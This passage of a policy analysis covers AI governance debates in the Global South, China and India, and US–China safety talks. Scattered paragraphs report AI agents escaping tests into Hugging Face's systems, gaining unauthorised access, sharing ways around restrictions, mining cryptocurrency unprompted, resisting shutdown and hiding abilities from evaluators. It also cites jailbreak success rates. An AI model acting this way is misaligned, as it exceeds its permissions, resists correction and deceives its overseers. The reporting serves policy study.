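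Privacy law usually protects an individual's data, but some participants thought of privacy as something a family or community decides together, because one person's data can damage everyone's reputation. On this view, the user's consent alone is not enough. Transparency meant being able to question a system and trust the answer. One participant described farmers who asked how an AI tool had predicted rain. Nobody could explain, and the farmers became uneasy about sharing their data, which a technical document about the model would not have helped.

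Participants judged fairness partly by who can use a system. A model might treat every user equally and still exclude people without electricity or a good internet connection. Participants also considered the treatment of people who label data and moderate content, who may see violent material for low pay and with little legal protection. Standard fairness tests examine a model's outputs, so they would miss both problems.

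Oguine and colleagues conclude that inclusion is not enough. They use the term "participatory extraction" for cases where a company consults a community and uses what it learns to improve its product, but gives the community no power to refuse. They recommend that local people be able to challenge a system's decisions and control how others use their data.

The study offers little evidence about Asia because only three participants were Asian, all from Bangladesh. At least one quotation is probably mislabelled, since a speaker listed as Bangladeshi says "we" while describing Māori families. The interviewers asked people to define each value "based on your cultural context", which encouraged them to look for differences. Safety was not among the five values, so the study cannot show whether people in different cultures disagree about the danger of an engineered pandemic. Oguine and colleagues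 acknowledge that their findings do not represent whole cultures.

The argument also has a political risk. A participant from Zambia objected that Westerners tell everyone else what human rights are. This objection can help a community protect its customs, but a government can also use it to dismiss complaints from its own citizens. Oguine and colleagues leave open how to balance local interpretations with shared commitments to human rights and safety.

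### China: equal rights to develop AI

In October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI summit, China set out its position in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The main principle is that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, presumably a reference to American limits on sales of advanced chips. It also called for developing countries to have more say and supported talks on a new institution within the United Nations.

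The initiative also covered safety. China wanted AI to remain under human control, governments to test systems according to their level of risk, and countries to cooperate against misuse by terrorists. These aims are close to those of the Western and Chinese scientists in the IDAIS meetings. But the initiative has no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, and it puts as much weight on a country's right to develop AI as on the dangers of doing so.

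The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published that July, was more practical. One of its 13 points is mainly about safety, covering risk assessment, emergency response, interpretability research and ways to trace misuse. Most of the others concern areas such as data centres, energy, industry and data. For *capacity-building*, which means giving countries the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI, the plan calls for leading countries to set up joint laboratories, train people and create shared datasets. It also proposes that countries recognise one another's safety assessments, which would spare a small country from repeating every test.

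President Xi Jinping took up the same themes at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) named openness first and security second. He wanted monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control", but he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". In other words, governments should guard against dangerous AI without using the danger as a reason to withhold technology from others.

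Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centres with ASEAN and five other regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training is modest, at about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. The weather system may matter more to a country that floods every year. This agenda is popular because a government can show voters a flood warning more easily than it can show them that it prevented a catastrophe.

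In 2026, Chinese officials gave more space to the dangers of advanced AI than they had in the 2025 plan, though they still put development first. Four of the 15 points in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) dealt mainly with security. One was that leading AI companies should develop their models prudently because the models could threaten power grids, banks and telecommunications. Another was that there should be clear limits on what AI agents may decide. The comparison is rough because the statement and the plan are different kinds of document. An agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, was also signed at the conference.

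### India's summit

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in February 2026, after Britain, South Korea and France. It was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India wanted to spread AI's benefits more widely and, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China. Hundreds of thousands of people attended, far more than the small gathering at Bletchley Park.

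The summit's declaration has seven pillars, which India called chakras. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists them as wider access to AI resources; economic growth and social good; secure and trusted AI; science; social empowerment; skills; and efficient and resilient systems. Safety falls under one of these, secure and trusted AI. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that everyone had accepted the idea of making AI resources available to all of society.

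The declaration was a success by diplomatic standards. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) names the United States, China, the European Union and Britain among the first 88 endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. These totals include international organisations, although some headlines counted only countries. China had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, so India attracted a wider group than South Korea had. But CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) makes clear that the principles are voluntary, and a government gives up little by supporting wider access in general terms.

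The summit also attracted pledges of money, which Nolan puts at $200 billion. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reports Vaishnaw's claim of more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone. If companies build what they promised, India will have far more computing power, but whether Indian universities and small firms can afford to use it is a better test of India's stated aim.

India and China agree about access but not about alliances. In November 2026 India joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on securing AI supply chains, which Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) places in the context of competition with China. The signatories look like the kind of exclusive group that China has opposed since 2023. But not all Indian experts want to follow Washington on safety. A month earlier,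 Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reported calls for rules designed for India, covering deepfakes, cyberattacks and other risks.

### Why open-weight models matter

Both groups care about open-weight models because poorer countries can use them now. A university in Phnom Penh cannot spend billions of dollars training a frontier model, but it can download one, adapt it to Khmer and run it on its own machines. Patient records can then stay in the country, and a foreign company cannot cut off access after a political dispute. Local researchers can also examine the model. Chua and colleagues describe free, open tools, such as Singapore's language models for the region and its software for testing AI, as one of the defining features of Southeast Asia's approach.

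Some of the most direct ways to prevent misuse would remove these benefits. For example, the London meeting of IDAIS asked for delayed or restricted access to dangerous models. A delay means lost sales for a developer in California, but it could leave a hospital that relies on free models with no suitable system. A rule that looks neutral would therefore harm some countries much more than others, and the countries harmed most could reasonably ask for something in return, such as supervised access to the restricted models.

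Open weights do not make a country independent, however, because it still needs chips and electricity and depends on the developer for the next version. China's commitment to openness has also become more qualified. In 2023 it called for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms. The 2025 plan referred to sharing "non-sensitive" resources. The 2026 conference statement supported open source "in a responsible manner", with protection for intellectual property and respect for companies' "independent choices". A Chinese company could keep its best model closed without contradicting any of these statements. China still promotes open source abroad, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a new plan that encourages countries to build open-source communities together.

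### What each group would change

The table compares the two groups' likely priorities with those of the IDAIS statements and the first AI summits. The entries are inferences from what each group has proposed.

| Priority | If scholars and nonprofits prevailed | If China's and India's governments prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, deepfakes and cybercrime | Up | Up |
| Tests in local languages and conditions | Up sharply | Up |
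| Data workers' pay and protection | Up | Little change |
| Communities' control over their data | Up | Little change, with control left to states |
| Computing power and training for poorer countries | Up | Up sharply |
| Open-weight models | Up, with local safeguards | Up, where it suits national companies |
| Loss of control | Less urgent for national governments, passed to regional bodies | Still an official concern, but with few specific duties |
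| Slowing frontier development | Down | Down |
| Removing barriers to trade in chips and AI | Little change | Up for China, mixed for India |

The groups would agree on much of this, especially training and computing power. They would disagree when a community wanted protection from its own government, for example from surveillance. In its initiative, China asks foreign suppliers to respect each country's laws and sovereignty, which does not help citizens who object to those laws.

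### Does a broader agenda weaken work on the gravest risks?

People who worry about catastrophe can reply that governments have limited time, money and expertise. If South Korea's six evaluators also had to test for cultural bias and job losses, they would have less time to test for biological weapons risks. If "safety" covers every harm, a government can also claim to be working on it without doing anything about the most dangerous systems.

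In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the Indian commentator MK (2026) makes this argument about a meeting in New Delhi. The article criticises the September 2026 declaration of BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes India and China. The declaration treated safety as one desirable outcome alongside access, innovation and growth. It asked for no restraint on frontier development, even though the head of Anthropic had just called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

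These incidents weaken Okolo's claim that the gravest risks are speculative, at least for loss of control over AI agents. Extinction remains a forecast, but AI systems have already broken out of tests and into other people's computers. MK does not want poorer countries to abandon their demand for access, and insists that a pause must not protect the lead of American and Chinese companies. The proposal would place independent evaluators inside frontier companies and set agreed thresholds that would trigger more tests or a temporary halt. Countries without such companies should have a say because they will suffer the disruption too.

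It is harder to show that the breadth of the BRICS agenda caused the omission. China and India both want to catch up with the United States in AI, and would probably have resisted a slowdown even at a meeting devoted to the subject. Narrower meetings have not secured binding limits either, since the promises companies made in Seoul were voluntary. The 2026 Shanghai statement had as broad an agenda as China's 2025 plan but gave more space to frontier risks.

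Some work also serves both agendas. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a request in a less common language can get past a model's safeguards, so weak safeguards in Thai endanger everyone. Better ones would protect local users from scams and could also stop a terrorist in another country. Chua and colleagues suggest that ASEAN countries share records of AI failures, including attacks that trick language models into ignoring their instructions. Those records would help people who study ordinary crime as well as those who study catastrophic misuse.

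Other work does not overlap much with frontier testing. A weather-warning system, a fairer wage for data workers and a family's right to refuse consent may all be worthwhile, but none of them helps anyone find out whether a model is deceiving its testers. When such work competes with frontier testing for staff or time at summits, one of them gets less. It is unclear how often this happens, because nobody seems to have compared institutes' spending on severe risks before and after they widened their remit.

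The reply is therefore more convincing about budgets and negotiations than about how to define "safety". Ministers could use the word for everything from deepfakes to unemployment without harming work on catastrophic risk, as long as some people worked only on that risk and had a budget that nobody could divert. The taskforce that Chua and colleagues propose for ASEAN would have such a mandate. But they suggest that it might eventually merge into ASEAN's general working group on AI, where its staff would have to compete with other priorities for attention.

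## The case for limiting engagement with China

China offers poorer countries open-weight models, training and a larger voice in AI governance. Some American security experts see these offers as ways for Beijing to extend its power, and they are just as suspicious of its offers to cooperate on safety. Few of them want to end all contact, but they want talks to be narrow and advanced chips kept out of China. They also doubt that Beijing would keep a promise that slowed its own AI companies.

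### McGuire's argument

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by Chris McGuire, makes the fullest version of this case. The Council on Foreign Relations published it shortly before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. McGuire led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

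McGuire concedes that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually require cooperation. But he argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists. He put China eight months behind, close enough to hope to catch up, and Chinese companies say that American chip controls are their biggest obstacle. Beijing will therefore use safety talks to ask for chips, as Chinese diplomats did in Geneva in 2024, and will refuse any limit that keeps it behind.

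China's attitude to arms control makes McGuire more pessimistic. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China's leaders have also never lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing substantial before the crisis, but nine months after it they agreed to set up a hotline and ban most nuclear tests. In 2024 China did agree with the United States that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks letting AI make that decision is probably the only military use of AI that both countries would give up.

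That leaves Washington with three options. It could relax its export controls and hope China behaves well, or wait for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing into cooperating. McGuire prefers the third, "maximum pressure", which means closing the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy or smuggle American chips, rent them in foreign data centres, or make their own with American equipment. This could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, and would keep its promises because the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating. Talks could continue in the meantime if they dealt only with safety.

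This is a better argument than saying that Beijing is untrustworthy, because it explains how Beijing's incentives might change. But it assumes that the United States would accept limits on its own AI once it was far ahead. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because the United States was leading and "whoever wins AI wins". A longer lead might make that attitude more common. The nuclear precedent is mixed. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union when they signed the test ban in 1963, but the two countries did not limit their missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

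### Is it bad faith?

McGuire also says that China has a poor record of keeping its arms-control commitments, but does not name one that it broke. Most of the evidence for bad faith on AI comes from a single round of talks, and the Chinese diplomats may have recited prepared points there because they had no power to do anything else. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution with both the skill to test models and authority over national security.

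China has sometimes tightened its rules under foreign criticism. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The Chinese government first praised the work, then punished him and brought its rules closer to international standards, at least on paper. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) use this case to show that agreement on risks is possible. The case is not a close parallel to AI, because China gave up little by banning edited babies, whereas it regards AI as essential to its economy and military.

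Singer, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment, has better evidence from AI itself. Singer points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder described the results as similar to Anthropic's. But McGuire's claim is about the government. SCSP, an American group that studies technological competition, finds in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that the Chinese specialists who worry about frontier risks appear to have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

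A different reply is to ask Beijing for less. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, object that McGuire treats the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. They instead want technical officials to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie scholar, for an arrangement in which each country takes precautions for its own reasons and tells the other about them. Bad faith matters less under this arrangement because neither country makes a promise it could break. The obvious drawback is that exchanging methods cannot stop either country from releasing a dangerous model.

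### "Red Lines"

McGuire is mainly concerned with what China might do if it caught up, while *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, is about what Chinese AI can already do. Daniel Remler, who previously led AI policy in a State Department office, examined systems from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu.

Remler sorts the dangers into three domains. The "kinetic" domain covers military uses, cyberattacks and concerns about biological weapons. The "cognitive" domain covers censorship, surveillance, propaganda and espionage. The "economic-technological" domain covers Chinese dominance of industries and foreign dependence on Chinese systems. The Communist Party can use AI directly in all these ways, but cheap, downloadable models can also spread its ideology and create security weaknesses abroad "even when no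 one in Beijing lifts a finger". Remler does not think a company's independence offers much protection, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services.

Remler wants Washington to judge Chinese models by their absolute abilities, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American one is better. This is also a problem for McGuire's strategy, since a longer American lead would not remove any ability that Chinese models already have.

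The six recommendations in "Red Lines" are milder than its description of the threat. Remler asks the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release, though the department had published only three such assessments. He also recommends classified testing and monthly meetings with allies. None of the six recommendations would stop American scientists from talking to Chinese ones. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the report and has also funded much of the AI safety field, so the dispute over China is partly within the field's own network of donors.

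According to the report, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Knight and Singer cite the same American government research, but use it to argue for cooperation. They add that standard methods of getting round safeguards worked 94% of the time on the DeepSeek model and 8% of the time on comparable American systems. The model they name, R1-0528, dates from 2025, so newer Chinese models may be better or worse. The figures are a good reason not to give that model access to a bank's accounts, but since anyone can download it, they are also a reason to want its developer to learn how to build better safeguards.

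In a reply to this emphasis on Chinese models, *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Imran Khalid, Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) points to two incidents in which OpenAI's agents got out of control. Agents posted about 18,000 times on an old German software wiki, sharing ways around their restrictions, and nearly 700 took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. No Chinese model or laboratory caused either incident. But Chinese companies have had smaller failures, including an Alibaba coding agent that mined cryptocurrency without being told to. The worst cases so far may be American partly because American companies have the most capable agents.

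### Knowledge that could leak

People who test models for dangerous abilities have to learn how to bring those abilities out. A method for getting a model to explain how to make a pathogen could help someone make one, as well as helping a government test its safeguards. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, because a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product. Sceptics therefore worry that safety talks will teach Chinese engineers things that speed up their work.

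Espionage makes this worry more serious. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that American officials accuse China of sending spies to Track II talks. The article gives no example, so it is hard to know how common this is or whether any spies learned anything valuable. The better-documented allegations concern *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. In September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it to copy American models. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the method, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Cancelling talks would not prevent distillation, because a company can get access to a model without attending them.

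Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share their methods for finding risks but not their findings. On biology, for example, the countries could discuss how to secure a laboratory and which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones, while keeping secret how experts get useful help from a model. They could also compare filters and other external safeguards, but not methods that depend on a model's inner workings. American scientists set a precedent during the Cold War when they told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

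This rule is sensible but difficult to apply. A detailed account of how to organise red-teaming may reveal which attacks work. The rule also excludes much of the research on whether a model is deceiving its testers, because some of the most promising methods examine the model's internal workings. Singer wants American officials to consult AI companies about what is safe to disclose. The companies know the technology best, but they have a commercial interest in keeping information from competitors.

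Information can also flow from China to the United States. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials see talks as a source of insight into China's progress and weaknesses. There seems to be no published case of a safety dialogue clearly helping a Chinese developer improve a model, but this is only weak reassurance, because officials who knew of one might keep it secret.

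### Chips for safety

Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would relax its export controls and China would promise to make its AI safer. McGuire opposes this, and so do the advocates of dialogue. Singer says Washington should reject any such deal, along with a broader bargain to end the competition. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips off the agenda. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) also thinks governments should not trade chips or tariffs for promises about risks that affect everyone.

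The deal would be lopsided because China could stop testing its models at any time, but the United States could not take back chips already running in Chinese data centres. The deal would also give Beijing a reason to delay precautions it might otherwise take for its own protection, in the hope of getting something in return.

Those who reject the deal still disagree about what should happen outside the talks. McGuire wants tighter controls, partly to build pressure for a later safety agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that controls may continue, but warn against using the safety talks to limit China's abilities. For example, they would not press China to give up open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as a disguised attempt to hold back its companies.

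Beijing may also be losing interest in such a trade. An adviser to the Chinese government said in September 2026 that Beijing might no longer need to link AI talks to chips, because Chinese companies had released impressive models since April. If so, talks would be easier to arrange, but chip controls would give Washington less leverage than McGuire hopes.

Analysts disagree about whether the controls work. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported them in 2023 because they seemed likely to keep frontier AI out of Chinese hands. By 2026 he was arguing that they had failed, according to an interview in The Wire China. McGuire can answer that nobody has yet tried controls without loopholes. He estimates that China will make about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies this year. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation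 on AI* puts the computing power China has access to at about a seventh of America's. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if they are roughly right, China relies heavily on foreign chips, and stricter enforcement could hurt it badly.

### Lending legitimacy

Chinese rules treat the control of political speech as part of making AI safe. Remler argues that when Chinese officials use the term "AI safety" abroad without defining it, they hide this authoritarian meaning. Foreigners who sign a joint statement or appear at a conference in Shanghai may then help make a government that censors its citizens look like a responsible leader. Remler also sees China's preference for the United Nations as a way to win support from developing countries while excluding independent organisations.

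Knight and Singer accept that the two countries will define many risks differently, and would limit cooperation to severe dangers that plainly threaten both. This meets the objection fairly well for biological weapons, because testing whether a model helps people make a virus does not require anyone to approve of censorship.

This answer is weaker for some other proposals. Xiao Qian, of the security studies centre at Tsinghua University, includes coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation among the areas for cooperation. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks in September 2026 that, according to SCSP, began with political security and warned that hostile forces could use fake videos to stir up unrest. A programme against "disinformation" might therefore help the police find people who spread true stories that the government dislikes. Organisers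 who want to avoid this would do better to work on fraud, where victims in both countries want help.

### The same suspicion in China

Many people in China suspect that American talk of AI safety is a cover for containment. An essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave them some evidence on 12 September 2026. He called for a global AI slowdown but also urged Washington to block Chinese purchases of advanced chips and the machines that make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for keeping China out of advanced AI, and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. Earlier that month, Thorbecke reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another means of containing China.

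State media have an obvious interest in saying this, but others share the suspicion. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wanted everyone to have cheap access to the most advanced AI and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He did not dismiss the dangers of AI. He expected it to surpass his own programming skills within a year, and felt forced to join the race anyway.

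In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026), Cai Cuihong, a scholar of American policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the history behind this suspicion. The first Trump administration restricted particular companies, such as Huawei, and the Biden administration then restricted the chips and equipment that China needed to build frontier AI. According to Cai, the second Trump administration is also trying to get other countries to adopt American AI systems and standards. A Chinese official who has watched these restrictions grow for almost a decade could reasonably ask whether safety will be the next justification for them.

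In *Shared safety responsibility*, an article for the state-run *China Daily*, Cai (2026) supports cooperation on testing methods, incident reports and crisis communication. But Cai says China would not accept American test results as an international standard, or "intrusive audits" of model weights, training data or core engineering details. Cai also argues that security should not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-weight models or scientific exchange.

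Cai's conditions protect Chinese companies from having to reveal their secrets, and American companies would probably ask for the same protection. But they also make McGuire's problem harder, because inspectors who cannot look at the weights or the training data will struggle to check whether either country is keeping an agreement. McGuire's strategy would confirm Cai's fears, since it combines safety talks with an open effort to keep China as far behind as possible. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in September what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also cut China off from frontier computing power.

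Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, answers with a proposal that requires very little trust. The two governments could begin by naming contacts whom each could call after a serious AI incident. If one country's faulty agent attacked the other's power grid, a quick call could keep the other from mistaking the accident for an act of war and retaliating. Even enemies can benefit from such a channel, and setting it up requires no model inspections. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that negotiators proposed a notification system for AI incidents less than three weeks after Xiao's article appeared.

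Xiao would start with work on misuse by criminals and terrorists, including voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber operations. A joint technical group could later address testing methods and incident reports. Xiao criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. That request conflicts with "maximum pressure", but perhaps less than it seems to, because Washington could keep its existing controls and still avoid announcing new ones right before talks.

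### Facts and strategy

Several of these disputes are about facts, at least in principle. If Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls, observers could see whether the gap between American and Chinese models grew. Governments could investigate whether earlier dialogues leaked useful techniques. Researchers can study whether one country could detect another's violations, which is mostly a technical question, before anyone signs an agreement. The new official dialogue will show whether Beijing is willing to discuss safety without asking for chips.

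The main disagreement about strategy is whether pressure would make Beijing more willing to accept limits or more certain that safety is a pretext. Past behaviour offers some guidance, but nobody can try both approaches and compare the results. Governments must also decide how much danger to accept while they wait for a stronger bargaining position. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 expected small groups to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, which is sooner than McGuire's strategy is likely to produce an agreement. The worry about legitimacy is partly a matter of values, because people who agree on the facts about Chinese censorship can still disagree about whether a modest gain in safety justifies a joint statement with the Chinese government.

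## Whether "AI safety" means the same thing in China

Remler's claim that Chinese officials give "AI safety" an authoritarian meaning depends on the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies, but Chinese speakers use *anquan* for food safety, cybersecurity and national security. An official in Beijing who warns of AI's *anquan* risks may mean a stolen database, a model that ignores a shutdown command or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party.

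Translators have not settled on one English translation. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes "safety/security" in his newsletter ChinAI, as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Official translators are less consistent. *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reprints the English text of a Chinese document that has "safety" in its title and "safety and security risks" in a heading.

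The word "safety" can have a broad meaning in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises a December 2024 essay from a think tank with close ties to China's national security authorities. The essay's list of AI risks includes deepfakes, cyberattacks and the danger that China will develop AI more slowly than other countries. It also recommends measures to stop people using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Western safety researchers would count the weapons risk as a safety problem too, but few would include falling behind a rival.

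Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment think Chinese and Western concerns are moving closer together. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Chinese policy experts are paying more attention to the risks that terrorists might use AI to build weapons and that AI could escape human control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further, writing that China "cares about the same safety risks as us".

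Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, calls much of this an "imagined convergence". Colville supports talks between scientists about catastrophic risks, but argues that the Party's political aims limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. Some of what the Chinese state calls safe AI would count as unsafe in a freer society. Colville considers AI that helps an authoritarian government shape public opinion to be a catastrophic risk in itself.

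Sheehan and Singer accept that control of political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change. They differ from Colville mainly in how much weight they give to newer documents, most of which are voluntary.

### The companies' promises and the regulator's standard

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, let outsiders see more of their work, and research frontier safety, especially for AI agents and robots.

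The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, asked the signatories to report by the following March on their safety teams and test data. According to Concordia AI, CAICT referred them to the risk frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. The commitments resemble those companies made in Seoul earlier in 2024, but the Seoul signatories put more emphasis on defining which risks would be too great to accept.

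CAICT and several partners presented an expanded version of the companies' safety commitments in Shanghai in July 2025. Wang (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reports that it added promises to guard against frontier risks and to cooperate internationally. Both versions are voluntary. SemiAnalysis later found published safety results for very few Chinese models, so the promise of openness has probably had little effect, although some of those models came out before that promise.

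Singer saw the commitments as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. Colville compares them with a standard that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, released in March 2025. The standard took effect that November. Developers must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before they can legally launch it in China, so this standard affects what companies do more directly than any voluntary pledge.

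The standard lists 31 main *anquan* risks. Violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the list, and include endangering national security, undermining national unity and promoting extremism. Some of the other risks match those in international standards. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every kind of content the service generates and every language it supports, and update it at least once a month.

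Colville also examined sample questions that a key body in the drafting process helped write. The questions test whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's move to democracy as an attack on national unity. Sellers marketed them as a supplement to the standard, so they are a guide to how insiders read it but do not have its force.

Ten of the 17 companies that signed the commitments had contributed to the standard. Colville concludes that they probably understood "safety and security" in the pledge as the standard does, with political security first. But their contributions may not show this, because a company has to help its regulator whatever it thinks of the rules, and its engineers can censor a chatbot while also worrying that it might deceive them. The companies also pledged to study the frontier safety of agents, which would be odd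 if they had only political content in mind.

Colville's evidence is much stronger on how the rules affect the models. Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and instead praised the government's work to protect ethnic minorities' traditions. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed. These are only a few questions, but Colville put at least one of them to DeepSeek's model through a foreign provider, which suggests that the political training is in the model itself and also affects foreigners who download it.

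### Three versions of the Governance Framework

The best evidence for convergence is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national standards committee under the CAC, has published every September since 2024. TC260 produced the latest version with government research centres, scientific institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| Version | On loss of control | Other main changes |
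|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Self-aware AI beyond human control, as an extreme case | General principles and a first list of risks |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A new principle on preventing it, with emergency shut-off mechanisms | Weapons knowledge, open-weight models, effects on jobs, a system for grading risks |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown, deceiving testers and escaping tests | AI agents, robots, autonomous cyberattacks |

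The first version was closer to a "declaration" of goals, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0 was more practical. It recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that "circuit breakers" be available to stop a system in an extreme situation. It also warned that extremists might learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from AI, and advised developers to leave sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. Seven months later, the scientists at the London meeting of IDAIS made a similar recommendation about biological knowledge.

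Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the dangers of open-weight models, which the government had generally encouraged. It warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models, and that one flawed model could spread its defects to everything other developers built on it. But the only remedy it offered was to assess these flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

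TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control mainly as speculation. It includes a box on models that reportedly disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, or hid their abilities when they detected an evaluation. It adds that models have broken out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, which sounds like OpenAI's account of the intrusion at Hugging Face two months earlier. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee or control.

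A Western safety researcher could have written most of that box. But the same document makes innovation "the first priority". It also uses *anquan* both for the risk that a model escapes its operators and for the risk that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, a reference to American trade policy.

The warnings themselves matter less than whether they turn into standards that companies have to meet. A TC260 white paper had already mentioned algorithms that improve themselves in 2019, and little seems to have come of it. Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from warnings to standards faster than the United States usually does. After the first framework, TC260 mapped out 24 current and future standards, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content have since come into force.

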